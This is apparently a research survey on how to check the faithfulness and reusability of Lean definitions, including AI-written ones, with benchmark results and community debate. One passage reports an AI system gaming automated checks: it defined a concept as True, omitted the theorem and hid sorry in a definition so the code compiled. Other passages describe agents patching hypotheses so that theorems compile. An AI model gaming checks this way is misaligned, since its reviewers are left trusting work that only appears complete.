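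For example, suppose a model defines a finite Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states, only for states numbered from 1 to n. In a later theorem about card shuffling, the states are the possible orders of the deck. Whoever states that theorem must either number all the orders or write a more general definition, so the theorem is a witness. The original definition is too narrow for later work, though it isn't false.

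Each model worked from two versions of the source. One was the verbatim textbook definitions, with any conventions the book had introduced earlier. The other was a clarified text that made each definition self-contained. Each model attempted all eight theories twice from each version, producing 16 sets of definitions per version.

| Model | Compatible sets from verbatim text | Compatible sets from clarified text |
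|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 7 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 5 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All models | 32 of 80 (40%) | 62 of 80 (77.5%) |

Working from verbatim text, each model succeeded between 25% and 50% of the time. These rates are rough because the 16 sets cover only eight different theories, and it would not be surprising for a model with a true success rate of about 80% to succeed on all 16.

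Compatibility is also a strict standard, because a theory has about 51 later statements and one witness fails the whole set. The average witness rate from verbatim text was 6.4% among the basic properties and between 11% and 15% in each later layer. An author who checks only that the basic properties can be stated will therefore miss some problems.

Clarifying the text made a large difference, but part of the improvement came from hindsight. Pan and colleagues consulted the later layers when they clarified the definitions, and added edge cases and hypotheses that the original text had left out. Someone formalizing an established theory can likewise read ahead in the book, but this isn't possible for a new theory whose later theorems don't exist yet.

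### What basic properties added to a model's judgment

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a model could pick out the incompatible sets in advance. They used 80 sets, ten for each theory, with 50 compatible and 30 incompatible. Most came from the verbatim text, but for three theories no verbatim set was compatible, so they used sets from the clarified text instead.

The researchers first gave the judge, GPT 5.6 Sol, only the informal definitions and the Lean code, and asked it to predict whether later statements could use the definitions naturally and faithfully. They asked five times about each set of definitions and took the majority verdict.

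| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 compatible sets | 32 | 18 |
| 30 incompatible sets | 9 | 21 |

*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (32 + 21)/80, or 66%, close to the 0.65 in the paper. This is barely better than accepting everything, which would be right for 50 of the 80 sets, or 62.5%. *Precision*, the share of accepted sets that are compatible, is 32/41, or 78%. The judge rejected 70% of the bad sets, but also 36% of the good ones.

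The researchers next gave the judge the formal statements of the basic properties too. Accuracy rose to 0.85 and precision to 0.86. The judge rejected 22 of the 30 incompatible sets (73%), only one more than before. The published figures imply that it rejected at most about four of the 50 compatible sets, compared with 18 earlier. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from rejecting fewer good definitions. With the later layers added, accuracy was slightly lower, between 0.81 and 0.82.

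Avoiding false alarms still has some value, because needlessly rewriting a good set of definitions would cost nine times as much as checking it. Writing a set cost $4.32 on average. The check added about 11%, with $0.27 for stating the basic properties and $0.21 for five calls to the judge.

The model only *stated* the basic properties and did not prove them, so this result doesn't measure how well sanity lemmas work. With the `MyPrime` definition, a model can write "1 is not prime" in Lean, and the statement looks right. The error appears when someone tries to prove it. The experiment shows that a reader can judge a definition better after seeing it in use, but not how many more errors a proof attempt would have caught or how much work the proofs would have taken.

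Compatibility also differs from faithfulness. A model could state Goldbach's conjecture and unique factorization with `MyPrime` without any wrapper or revision, so the definition would have no witnesses unless the model noticed that the resulting statements were unfaithful. The Markov chain definition with numbered states is faithful for the chains it covers but would fail the test.

The improvement from 0.65 to 0.85 may be partly due to the setup of the comparison. A set counted as incompatible if it had a witness in any layer, including the basic properties, so the judge that saw those properties could sometimes see the problem itself, such as a wrapper around a definition, instead of having to predict it. This judge was also asked whether the definitions were compatible with the statements in front of it, rather than with future statements.

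In the study, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote some of the definitions, formalized all the later statements, reported its own workarounds and judged the results. If it overlooked an error while formalizing, the set would count as compatible. It might then overlook the same error as the judge, and the study would record the verdict as correct.

The researchers checked 20 selected witnesses by hand and confirmed that all of them came from real defects or poor choices in the definitions, which suggests that false alarms are uncommon. They describe no similar check of the statements that the model labeled as having no workaround, so the number of missed problems is unknown.

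### One good definition in 62

Pan and colleagues mention a case study, Ilin and Nugent's *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), in which only one of 62 definitions by an AI agent was "correct and reusable". The study's criticism is mainly about reuse.

Ilin and Nugent had the agent Claude Code write a formal proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which is about sheaf cohomology. Sheaf cohomology assigns to a space and some data on it a sequence of groups that measure how far local data fail to fit together globally. The theorem is that, on a suitable kind of space, every group beyond the space's dimension is zero. Ilin and Nugent wrote the formal statement by hand, using only Mathlib's definitions, and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. The agent produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine days.

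The 62 new definitions occur only in the proof, so they can't change what the theorem means even if they are wrong. The two researchers wrote the statement this way for that reason.

One of them, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code. Of the 62 definitions, the reviewer judged only `TopCat.closedIncl`, the inclusion of a closed set in a larger space, to be "done the correct way". The agent had probably copied its design from Mathlib's existing version for open sets. The reviewer considered the other 61 poorly made and of little use for future work.

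Most of the faults they describe would not make a theorem false. One definition merely renamed the condition that n is less than the dimension of the space, which stopped some of Lean's automation from recognizing the condition. Two others were essentially the same definition under different names. The agent had also defined finitely generated subsheaves only for abelian groups, the one case the proof needed, although the idea applies much more widely.

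One definition had a misleading name, which matters more for faithfulness. The name referred to cohomology and filtered colimits, but the definition was equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections`, which involves neither. A person who relied on the name would misunderstand any statement that used the definition.

The 1 in 62 figure therefore measures the rate of good library design. The study does not count unfaithful definitions separately, and there may be none.

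Ilin and Nugent turned the review comments into a checklist, which AI agents worked through for about two weeks. The same expert then reviewed the code again.

| Part of the code | After the revision |
|---|---|
| File names and organization | Fixed |
| Theorem statements | Every requested generalization made, but few useful ones beyond those |
| Proofs | Better, though some files were still hard to read |
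| Lemmas for using existing concepts | Partly improved |
| Definitions | No noticeable improvement |

The agents did well when a request had a clear end point, such as removing an unnecessary hypothesis from a theorem. Choosing a definition requires judgment about future uses, and an agent has no simple way to check that it has finished.

The reviewer had also asked for general lemmas about cohomology, so that later proofs would not need to unfold its definition. The agents wrote a file of almost 800 lines and listed 24 lemmas at the top. This file made the later ones much cleaner. All the lemmas were true and the kernel had accepted them, but most served one particular step of this proof. The agents produced a much better set of lemmas for dimension, which is a simpler concept.

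The study covered one project and had one reviewer, who was also an author, so the exact proportion means little. But it shows that expert review can find a kind of fault that a finished proof does not reveal, and that explaining the fault to an agent may not be enough to get it fixed.

### Can language models review like people?

*MathlibPR* tests whether language models can predict the outcome of Mathlib's human review. The benchmark has 15,895 versions of contributions, all of which passed the automated build. Mathlib accepted 11,409 of them. The other 4,486 were either revised before acceptance or never accepted.

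Two AI agents each examined 500 accepted versions and 500 others, with access to the surrounding library code. Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly classified 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others. That averages 52%, compared with 50% for approving everything. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly classified 38% of the accepted versions and 12% of the others. Much of its low score came from reviews that counted as errors because they timed out or had the wrong format.

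The researchers tested four smaller models differently, comparing the scores each model gave to an early version of a contribution and to the version Mathlib accepted. The two models that gave enough usable answers did no better than chance when given all the available information.

The systems didn't always give a correct reason for a correct verdict. The researchers examined 12 correct rejections, three from each of four systems. Codex identified the human reviewers' concern in two of its three cases and part of it in the third. Claude Code identified part of the concern in all three of its cases. The other two systems' six explanations were unrelated to the documented concerns or unsupported by them.

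These results understate what current models can do, because GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off and more capable models have appeared since. The benchmark also judges whole contributions, so it doesn't separate wrong definitions from the other reasons a contributor may have revised a version, such as a poor name, a missing docstring or a slow proof. Acceptance doesn't prove that a definition is faithful, either. The version of Mathlib's surreal inverse that made 1/(1/2) infinite had passed review, so a benchmark of this kind would count it as ready to merge.

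The benchmark gives some indirect evidence about human review. In at least 3,687 accepted contributions, someone changed an earlier version that already compiled. This shows that work often continues after the automated checks pass, but not how many of the changes corrected a definition or how many wrong definitions reviewers missed.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models whether a formal statement contains a particular type of error. They used 92 problems with known labels and asked about six types of error for each. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person using it to screen statements would see about three false alarms for every correct warning.

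The models did best on "definition mismatches", where a statement uses the wrong Mathlib concept or an outdated one. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of errors found into a number from 0 to 1, were 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.54 for GPT-5.2. For errors in translating the premises or the goal, the scores were only 0.18 and 0.15. The difference may arise because a wrong library concept is often visible in the text. The result is encouraging for checking the choice of library definition, but it doesn't show how well models find a missing condition inside a new definition. The researchers also chose the problems because people had already labelled their errors, so the set can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

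Scores can be much higher on other tests. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide whether a formal statement matches its informal version, and it reached an F1 score of 0.88. Another language model created the unfaithful examples by inserting errors into correct statements. Planted errors of known types may be easier to recognize than errors people or models make while trying to be correct. The researchers also removed auxiliary definitions from the Mathlib training examples, leaving only theorem statements. The score is therefore evidence about checking theorems and has little bearing on new definitions.

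### What automatic checks find

Finding some errors doesn't require a language model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for common hazards in Lean statements, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. The programs try to prove that the hazard can't occur, and issue a warning only if they fail. The researchers compare these programs to unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers write for their code.

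The programs produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in total, and proved that 398 of these warnings were real defects. Half of the proven defects were unsound axioms in a single benchmark, and 79 were counterexamples to the statements. Many problems also appear in several versions, so dividing the warnings by the number of problems would not give a reliable error rate. The programs take little compute and find the same errors each time, but they detect only the hazards they were programmed to detect.

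*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an attempt to check the novelty of mathematical articles with Lean. At one stage, when the project relied on compilation and simple automatic checks, the AI system defined `CongruentNumber` as `True`. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all rational, but under this definition every number qualifies. The code compiled and passed a check for the presence of a substantive declaration.

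After the developers strengthened the instructions against trivial definitions, the system wrote a correct definition for the same article but left out the theorem. In another case, it put `sorry` inside an auxiliary definition, which then had a name and type but no content. In another, the definitions were faithful but the code contained only half of the intended statement. There were five such failures in all, and each new check failed to catch the next one.

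A lemma stating that 0 is not a congruent number would have exposed the trivial definition, because the lemma is false when the definition is `True`. Its proof under the correct definition is short, since a right triangle with positive sides can't have area 0.

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that human auditing is unavoidable. Its example comes from percolation theory, the study of networks whose connections are open or closed at random, where a system defined an event as the set of all outcomes. A typical event in this field is that an infinite path of open connections exists. The paper claims that no automatic test can establish that the definition is unacceptable, but this is too strong for this mistake. If every connection is closed, no such path exists, so the event should have probability 0, whereas the set of all outcomes always has probability 1. Lean can automatically check a lemma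 stating this, but somebody has to know enough about percolation to write the lemma or to recognize that a model has written the right one.

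## What sanity lemmas cannot establish

### Examples that fit more than one definition

Suppose an author defines a prime as 2, 3, 5, 7, or any number above 7 that none of these four divides. This definition agrees with Mathlib's `Nat.Prime` on every number up to 120, so a test of the first hundred numbers would pass. But it wrongly counts 121, which is 11 × 11, as prime. Testing more numbers would expose the mistake, but for any finite list of examples there is a wrong definition that gives the right answer on all of them.

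Testing at random points has the same weakness. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes an AI-written Lean version of the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work on functions such as the gamma function Γ. The paper's numerical check picks points in a formula's domain and calculates both sides, so it can miss a formula that fails only at isolated points. For example, the rule Γ(s + 1) = s·Γ(s) requires s ≠ 0. Mathlib gives Γ(0) the default value 0, so at s = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Without the condition, the theorem is false, but randomly chosen complex numbers would almost never include 0.

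Choosing tests against plausible mistakes reduces this problem, and a characterization theorem removes it. For primes, two lemmas are enough:

- Every number with the property is at least 2 and, whenever it divides a product of two numbers, divides one of them.
- Every number of at least 2 whose only divisors are 1 and itself has the property.

A definition that is too broad fails the first lemma, and one that is too narrow fails the second. For instance, a definition that admits 121 fails the first lemma because 121 divides 11 × 11 but not 11.

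The real numbers and Ext can be characterized by their properties, but many concepts can't usefully be. "Polynomial with odd coefficients" has no simpler description than its definition, so a characterization would only repeat it. The hard cases are long definitions without an agreed list of properties, such as Mathlib's models with corners, where contributors disagreed about which shapes to admit. Tests can rule out some definitions in these cases, but they can't settle which one is right. Even a characterization theorem convinces only a reader who accepts that its properties describe the intended concept.

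### Tests that rest on other definitions

The two lemmas about primes use Mathlib's definition of divisibility, which could also be wrong. Lemmas that check divisibility would in turn rely on the definition of multiplication, and so on. In the liquid tensor experiment, the strongest test of Ext relied on the project's own definition of a δ-functor.

The danger is greatest when a definition and its sanity lemma use the same faulty part. In the rounding version of natural density, Lean rounds the proportion of numbers in a set down to 0 or 1. Suppose the author also defines upper and lower density from these rounded proportions, and proves that a set has density d exactly when its upper and lower densities both equal d. The lemma is true, but it would hold for any bounded sequence, so it gives no evidence that the proportions are right.

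The chain of definitions is finite, though, and a program can list it. In the translation of Gallier's logic textbook, which does not use Mathlib, Feng and colleagues count 79 Lean declarations behind one early theorem, the soundness of a proof system for propositional logic. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system for checking the proofs in statistics papers with Lean and AI agents. It includes a script that traces everything a theorem depends on and lists each item the project introduced, along with the audit record that covers it.

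A project built on Mathlib can usually stop checking at heavily used definitions such as divisibility or the real numbers, though not at every Mathlib definition, as the surreal inverse showed. A project can also build its own base of well-tested definitions. Mei and Douglas allow only one definition of each special function, so every formula that contains the function tests the same definition. Their numerical check compares that definition with mpmath, a separate Python library, so it doesn't depend on further Lean definitions, but each Lean function must be matched to the right Python one.

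### One misunderstanding, two texts

An author who believes that 1 is prime will see the theorem `myPrime_one` as a successful test of `MyPrime`. Writing more tests won't help, because they will reflect the same belief. Likewise, an AI system that writes both a definition and its sanity lemmas may repeat the same mistake in both.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect in software. The researchers had five language models write Python functions for standard programming tasks, kept faulty solutions, and asked for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written before any code detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers discarded the faults that the benchmarks' own tests exposed most easily.

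*Coding Triangle* (2025) suggests that such tests inflate pass rates mostly because their expected answers are wrong, rather than because their inputs are poorly chosen. When a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When it supplied random inputs and the researchers took the outputs from correct solutions, the difference was at most 5%. The models' own tests still caught some errors. Neither study involved Lean definitions, and both used models weaker than today's best, so the percentages may not carry over.

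Writing sanity lemmas before the definition prevents them from copying a slip in it. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes Trellis, a system that fixes a set of approved Lean statements before its agents begin. Fixing sanity lemmas in the same way would also stop an agent from changing a lemma that its definition fails. But an author who believes that 1 is prime can still write that error into both the lemmas and the definition.

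One can also derive the tests from the source text. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a language model test small Python programs. The model caught 27 of 30 bugs when it had the full specification, but only 2 when it had just a short description of the program and instructions to plan its tests case by case. In the main comparison, tests written from the short description with a reminder to cover edge cases rejected 33% of correct programs, while tests written from the specification rejected none. Doubling the number of tests barely helped.

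The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the researchers wrote most of the tasks themselves and left edge cases out of the short descriptions, so the model often had no way to know what the program should do. But an agent writing a definition can also be unaware of a condition. If it overlooks one at the end of a long textbook passage, as happened with the eigenvariable condition, it won't test for that condition unless something makes it reread the passage. Writing one lemma for each clause of the source makes it do so. For a prime number, the clause "greater than 1" becomes the lemma that 1 is not prime.

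The third remedy is to have a second person or a different model read the formal statement. Mei and Douglas have one model translate the Lean statement and its definitions into English, with the comments removed so that it can't repeat what the author meant to write. Another model then compares the translation with the source. On their own collection of special-function statements, 5 of the 105 statements that passed all of their checks were wrong, compared with 28 of the 178 that a single GPT-5.5 judge accepted. But their method flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for the single judge. These figures include the effect of the numerical and vacuity checks, so they don't show how much the second reader contributed.

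These remedies work against different mistakes.

| Mistake | Tests by the author, after the definition | Tests by the author, before it | Tests from the source text | Tests by another expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in Lean, such as division that rounds down | May copy it | Likely to expose it | Likely to expose it | Likely to expose it |
| A false belief, such as that 1 is prime | Share it | Share it | Expose it if the source covers the case | Likely to expose it |
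| A condition missing from the source | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it | May expose it |

### Vacuous tests

A sanity lemma can itself be vacuous. The faulty condition from CombiBench, for example, can be written as a definition of the smallest period N of a two-letter sequence W:

```lean
def IsSmallestPeriod (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=
  Function.Periodic W N ∧ ∀ M < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W M
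```

Since 0 is a period of every sequence, no positive N satisfies the faulty definition. A natural sanity lemma is that a positive smallest period N divides every other period M. The usual proof assumes that N does not divide M. The remainder of M divided by N is then a period smaller than N, which contradicts the choice of N. This proof also works for the faulty definition and looks normal. But the lemma then holds only vacuously, because no such N exists, so it is not the good evidence it appears to be.

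The repair is to prove that something satisfies the hypotheses:

```lean
example : ∃ W N, 0 < N ∧ IsSmallestPeriod W N
```

With the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … and N = 2, the proof fails at M = 0. If the definition is restricted to positive M, the proof succeeds and the law is not vacuous.

The theorem in the benchmark needs its own witness to show that its hypotheses can all hold at once. In the original problem, as given by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the smallest period of a sequence must exceed 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. The sequence that repeats "aab" has smallest period 3, which exceeds 2¹, so it is a witness for n = 1.

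An AI judge accepted Mei and Douglas's Lean version of a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A reviewer then found that two of its hypotheses, one about the order of the zeros and one about the completeness of the list, contradicted each other. Mei and Douglas responded by adding a check for vacuous theorems. Their program replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, probably because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses.

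This check would miss the lemma about periods. The lemma's proof starts by supposing that N does not divide M, so it uses the conclusion and would fail after the replacement. Proving that a witness exists is more work but doesn't depend on how the lemma was proved.

The witness should also be an ordinary object. In the earlier example, the zero space satisfied the faulty definition of a p-Banach space, so using it as the witness would have proved very little. A witness also gives no protection against a definition that everything satisfies. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, screens for eleven suspicious patterns, including a central concept defined as `True`.

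Witnesses can be hard to construct. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) has a Lean proof about a family of curved spaces, all of which are conjectured to be known symmetric examples called Wolf spaces. If the Lean definitions excluded every space, the theorem would be vacuous. Constructing the Wolf spaces in Lean would rule this out, but nobody has done so yet. Instead, a GPT-6-Astra agent spent several hours trying to prove a case beyond the paper's reach, or to refute one of the published results that the proof assumed. It did not prove the further case, which would have been easy if no space satisfied the definitions. This is some evidence that the definitions are not empty, though much weaker than an example would be. The agent also found wrong claims in two of the published sources.

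### Is building a theory test enough?

In the discussion that Petrin began, Violeta Hernández argued that if a definition is wrong, "some of the basic results will almost inevitably break". On this view, separate sanity lemmas are hardly necessary, because anyone who develops the theory will run into the error. The error in the surreal inverse was found this way. But `StrictOrder.cof`, which Hernández also mentioned, had caused little trouble even though it was wrong for partial orders. In the same discussion, Michael Rothgang recommended both proving an interesting theorem about a new definition and asking an experienced Lean user to check it.

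The failure of a standard result also helps only if someone then corrects the definition. Suppose an agent inherits `MyPrime`, which counts 1 as prime, and has to prove unique factorization, which is false under that definition. The agent can add the hypothesis that no factor equals 1. The theorem then compiles, `MyPrime` stays as it is, and the next theorem needs the same hypothesis. Or the agent can define a factorization as a list of `MyPrime` numbers without any 1s. This is harder to notice because the theorem now looks exactly like the one in the textbook. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) warns that such an obligation can end up in a definition.

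Feng and colleagues found that their agents worked around faulty definitions. People with graduate training in logic spent about six months of working time on the project, across more than 600 recorded issues, and directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Building the theory produced signs of trouble, but a person often had to trace them to a definition. More recent models may be better at this, but even with the recent models that Pan and colleagues tested, some faults in definitions first showed up in research-level theorems.

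So the argument from theory-building is fairly strong for a library whose maintainers are willing to change definitions, but weak for a project whose agents only have to make the next theorem compile. In such a project, a hypothesis that appears in many lemmas but not in the source, such as "p ≠ 1", is a good reason to recheck the definition.

### The dispute over a canonical source

All of these tests require an intended concept to test against. In December 2025, Lean users argued on their chat server about whether Mathlib could supply one for every mathematical term.

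The argument began in Schmitt (2025), *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals (with Lean formalizat.)*. Johannes Schmitt, a geometer with no experience of Lean, had used AI tools to formalize part of a proof by GPT-5 and asked whether the formal version was right. Kevin Buzzard replied that he had always resisted trusting AI to write definitions. He later added that it made sense for Mathlib to become a "canonical" source for every definition in use. Keeping everything in one shared library had served the community well.

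Timothy Chow agreed with the sentiment but not with a literal reading of it. The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's version has the default value (γ − log 4π)/2 there, where γ is Euler's constant. Making this value part of the official definition would make no sense.

James Hanson objected more strongly. He thought there was far too much mathematics for a single source to cover, and that concepts can go for decades without settling into one form. Commelin's later impression of Mathlib's coverage supports the first point. In *O(1000) definitions for Annals* (Commelin, 2026), he questioned Buzzard's estimate that the journal *Annals of Mathematics* needed about a thousand definitions. Mathlib already had 124,201 definitions, so needing only a thousand more would mean the work was 99% complete, but it felt like 10% or less to Commelin.

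Hanson's examples of technical distortions included 1/0 = 0, the separate "additive groups", and a fact he had proved in Lean, that the third component of the rational number 1/2 is a bijection. Mathlib stores a rational number with a proof that its denominator isn't zero, and in Lean such a proof is technically a function. Commelin thought the bijection example was unfair, because nobody would meet it in ordinary use. Aaron Hill pointed out that Mathlib could contain a good version of every definition without everything in it being meaningful. Hanson objected on principle that people couldn't call the library canonical and then ask readers to overlook parts of it.

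In the discussion that split off from Schmitt's, Chow pointed out that a group in Lean's type theory is not literally the same thing as a group in set theory. Proving the two equivalent requires a third formal system, and there are several to choose from. A formal proof also cannot settle whether any of these definitions expresses the informal concept.

Buzzard answered that Sylow's theorems, a standard set of results about finite groups, don't depend on how a system encodes groups. Chow granted that there is usually no real controversy, but cited Sergei Artemov's work as an exception. Artemov disputes the standard formalization of "consistent". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem seems to rule out ordinary arithmetic proving its own consistency, but under Artemov's version it can, so the answer depends on which definition is used.

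As a compromise, Schmitt proposed giving each concept a cluster of closely linked definitions, so that users could pick whichever suited them. Oliver Nash replied that Mathlib already does this for some concepts, such as perfect fields. `PerfectField` requires that no irreducible polynomial has a repeated root. `PerfectRing` requires that every element of a ring has exactly one p-th root, for a prime p. Mathlib has theorems linking the two where both apply. Nash's objection to having many versions of each lemma still applied, but Commelin thought that linked definitions might become necessary more often as the library grows.

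Chow is right that no sanity lemma can prove faithfulness. Hanson's examples are also a reason not to treat Mathlib's wording as the final authority on what mathematicians mean. But someone judging a theorem only needs to know which concept that theorem's source uses and whether the formal definition agrees with it, which is easier than deciding what "group" or "tree" means everywhere. If the source is ambiguous, the author can state in the docstring which meaning the definition follows, and choose tests on which the meanings differ.

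### How much checking a definition needs

Definitions that occur only inside a proof need no check for faithfulness. Any other definition should be checked more carefully the more statements depend on it and the less independent scrutiny it has had.

| | In the statement of one theorem | In many statements, or in a widely cited result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily used library definition | Read it and check its conventions and default values | The same |
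| Rarely used library definition | Also find or prove one lemma that an error would break | Also find or prove a characterization or an equivalence lemma |
| New definition by a person who knows the subject | Compare each line with the source; prove an example, a non-example and a boundary case | Also prove a characterization or an equivalence lemma, and ask a second expert to read it |
| New definition by an AI system, or by someone new to the subject or to Lean | The same tests, taken from the source by someone else; an expert reads every line | All of the above before anyone builds on it |

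The last row describes Schmitt's project. Eric Vergo collected about 18 declarations into one file. People needed to read these declarations because no proof could establish that they were correct. Kim Morrison asked for a prominent warning that nobody should trust the main result without reading and understanding that file.

Morrison also made the file easier to check. One definition was a function that changes two entries of a list of numbers, and Lean needed several supporting lemmas to confirm that the result was a valid list. Morrison proposed a relation that only states when one list is a modified version of another. It needs no such lemmas, so a person has less to read.

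Checking a formal definition doesn't cover later changes to it. In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, a separate auditing agent repeats its review whenever someone changes the statement of a main theorem or any of the project's own definitions that the theorem depends on. Projects written by people could adopt the same rule.
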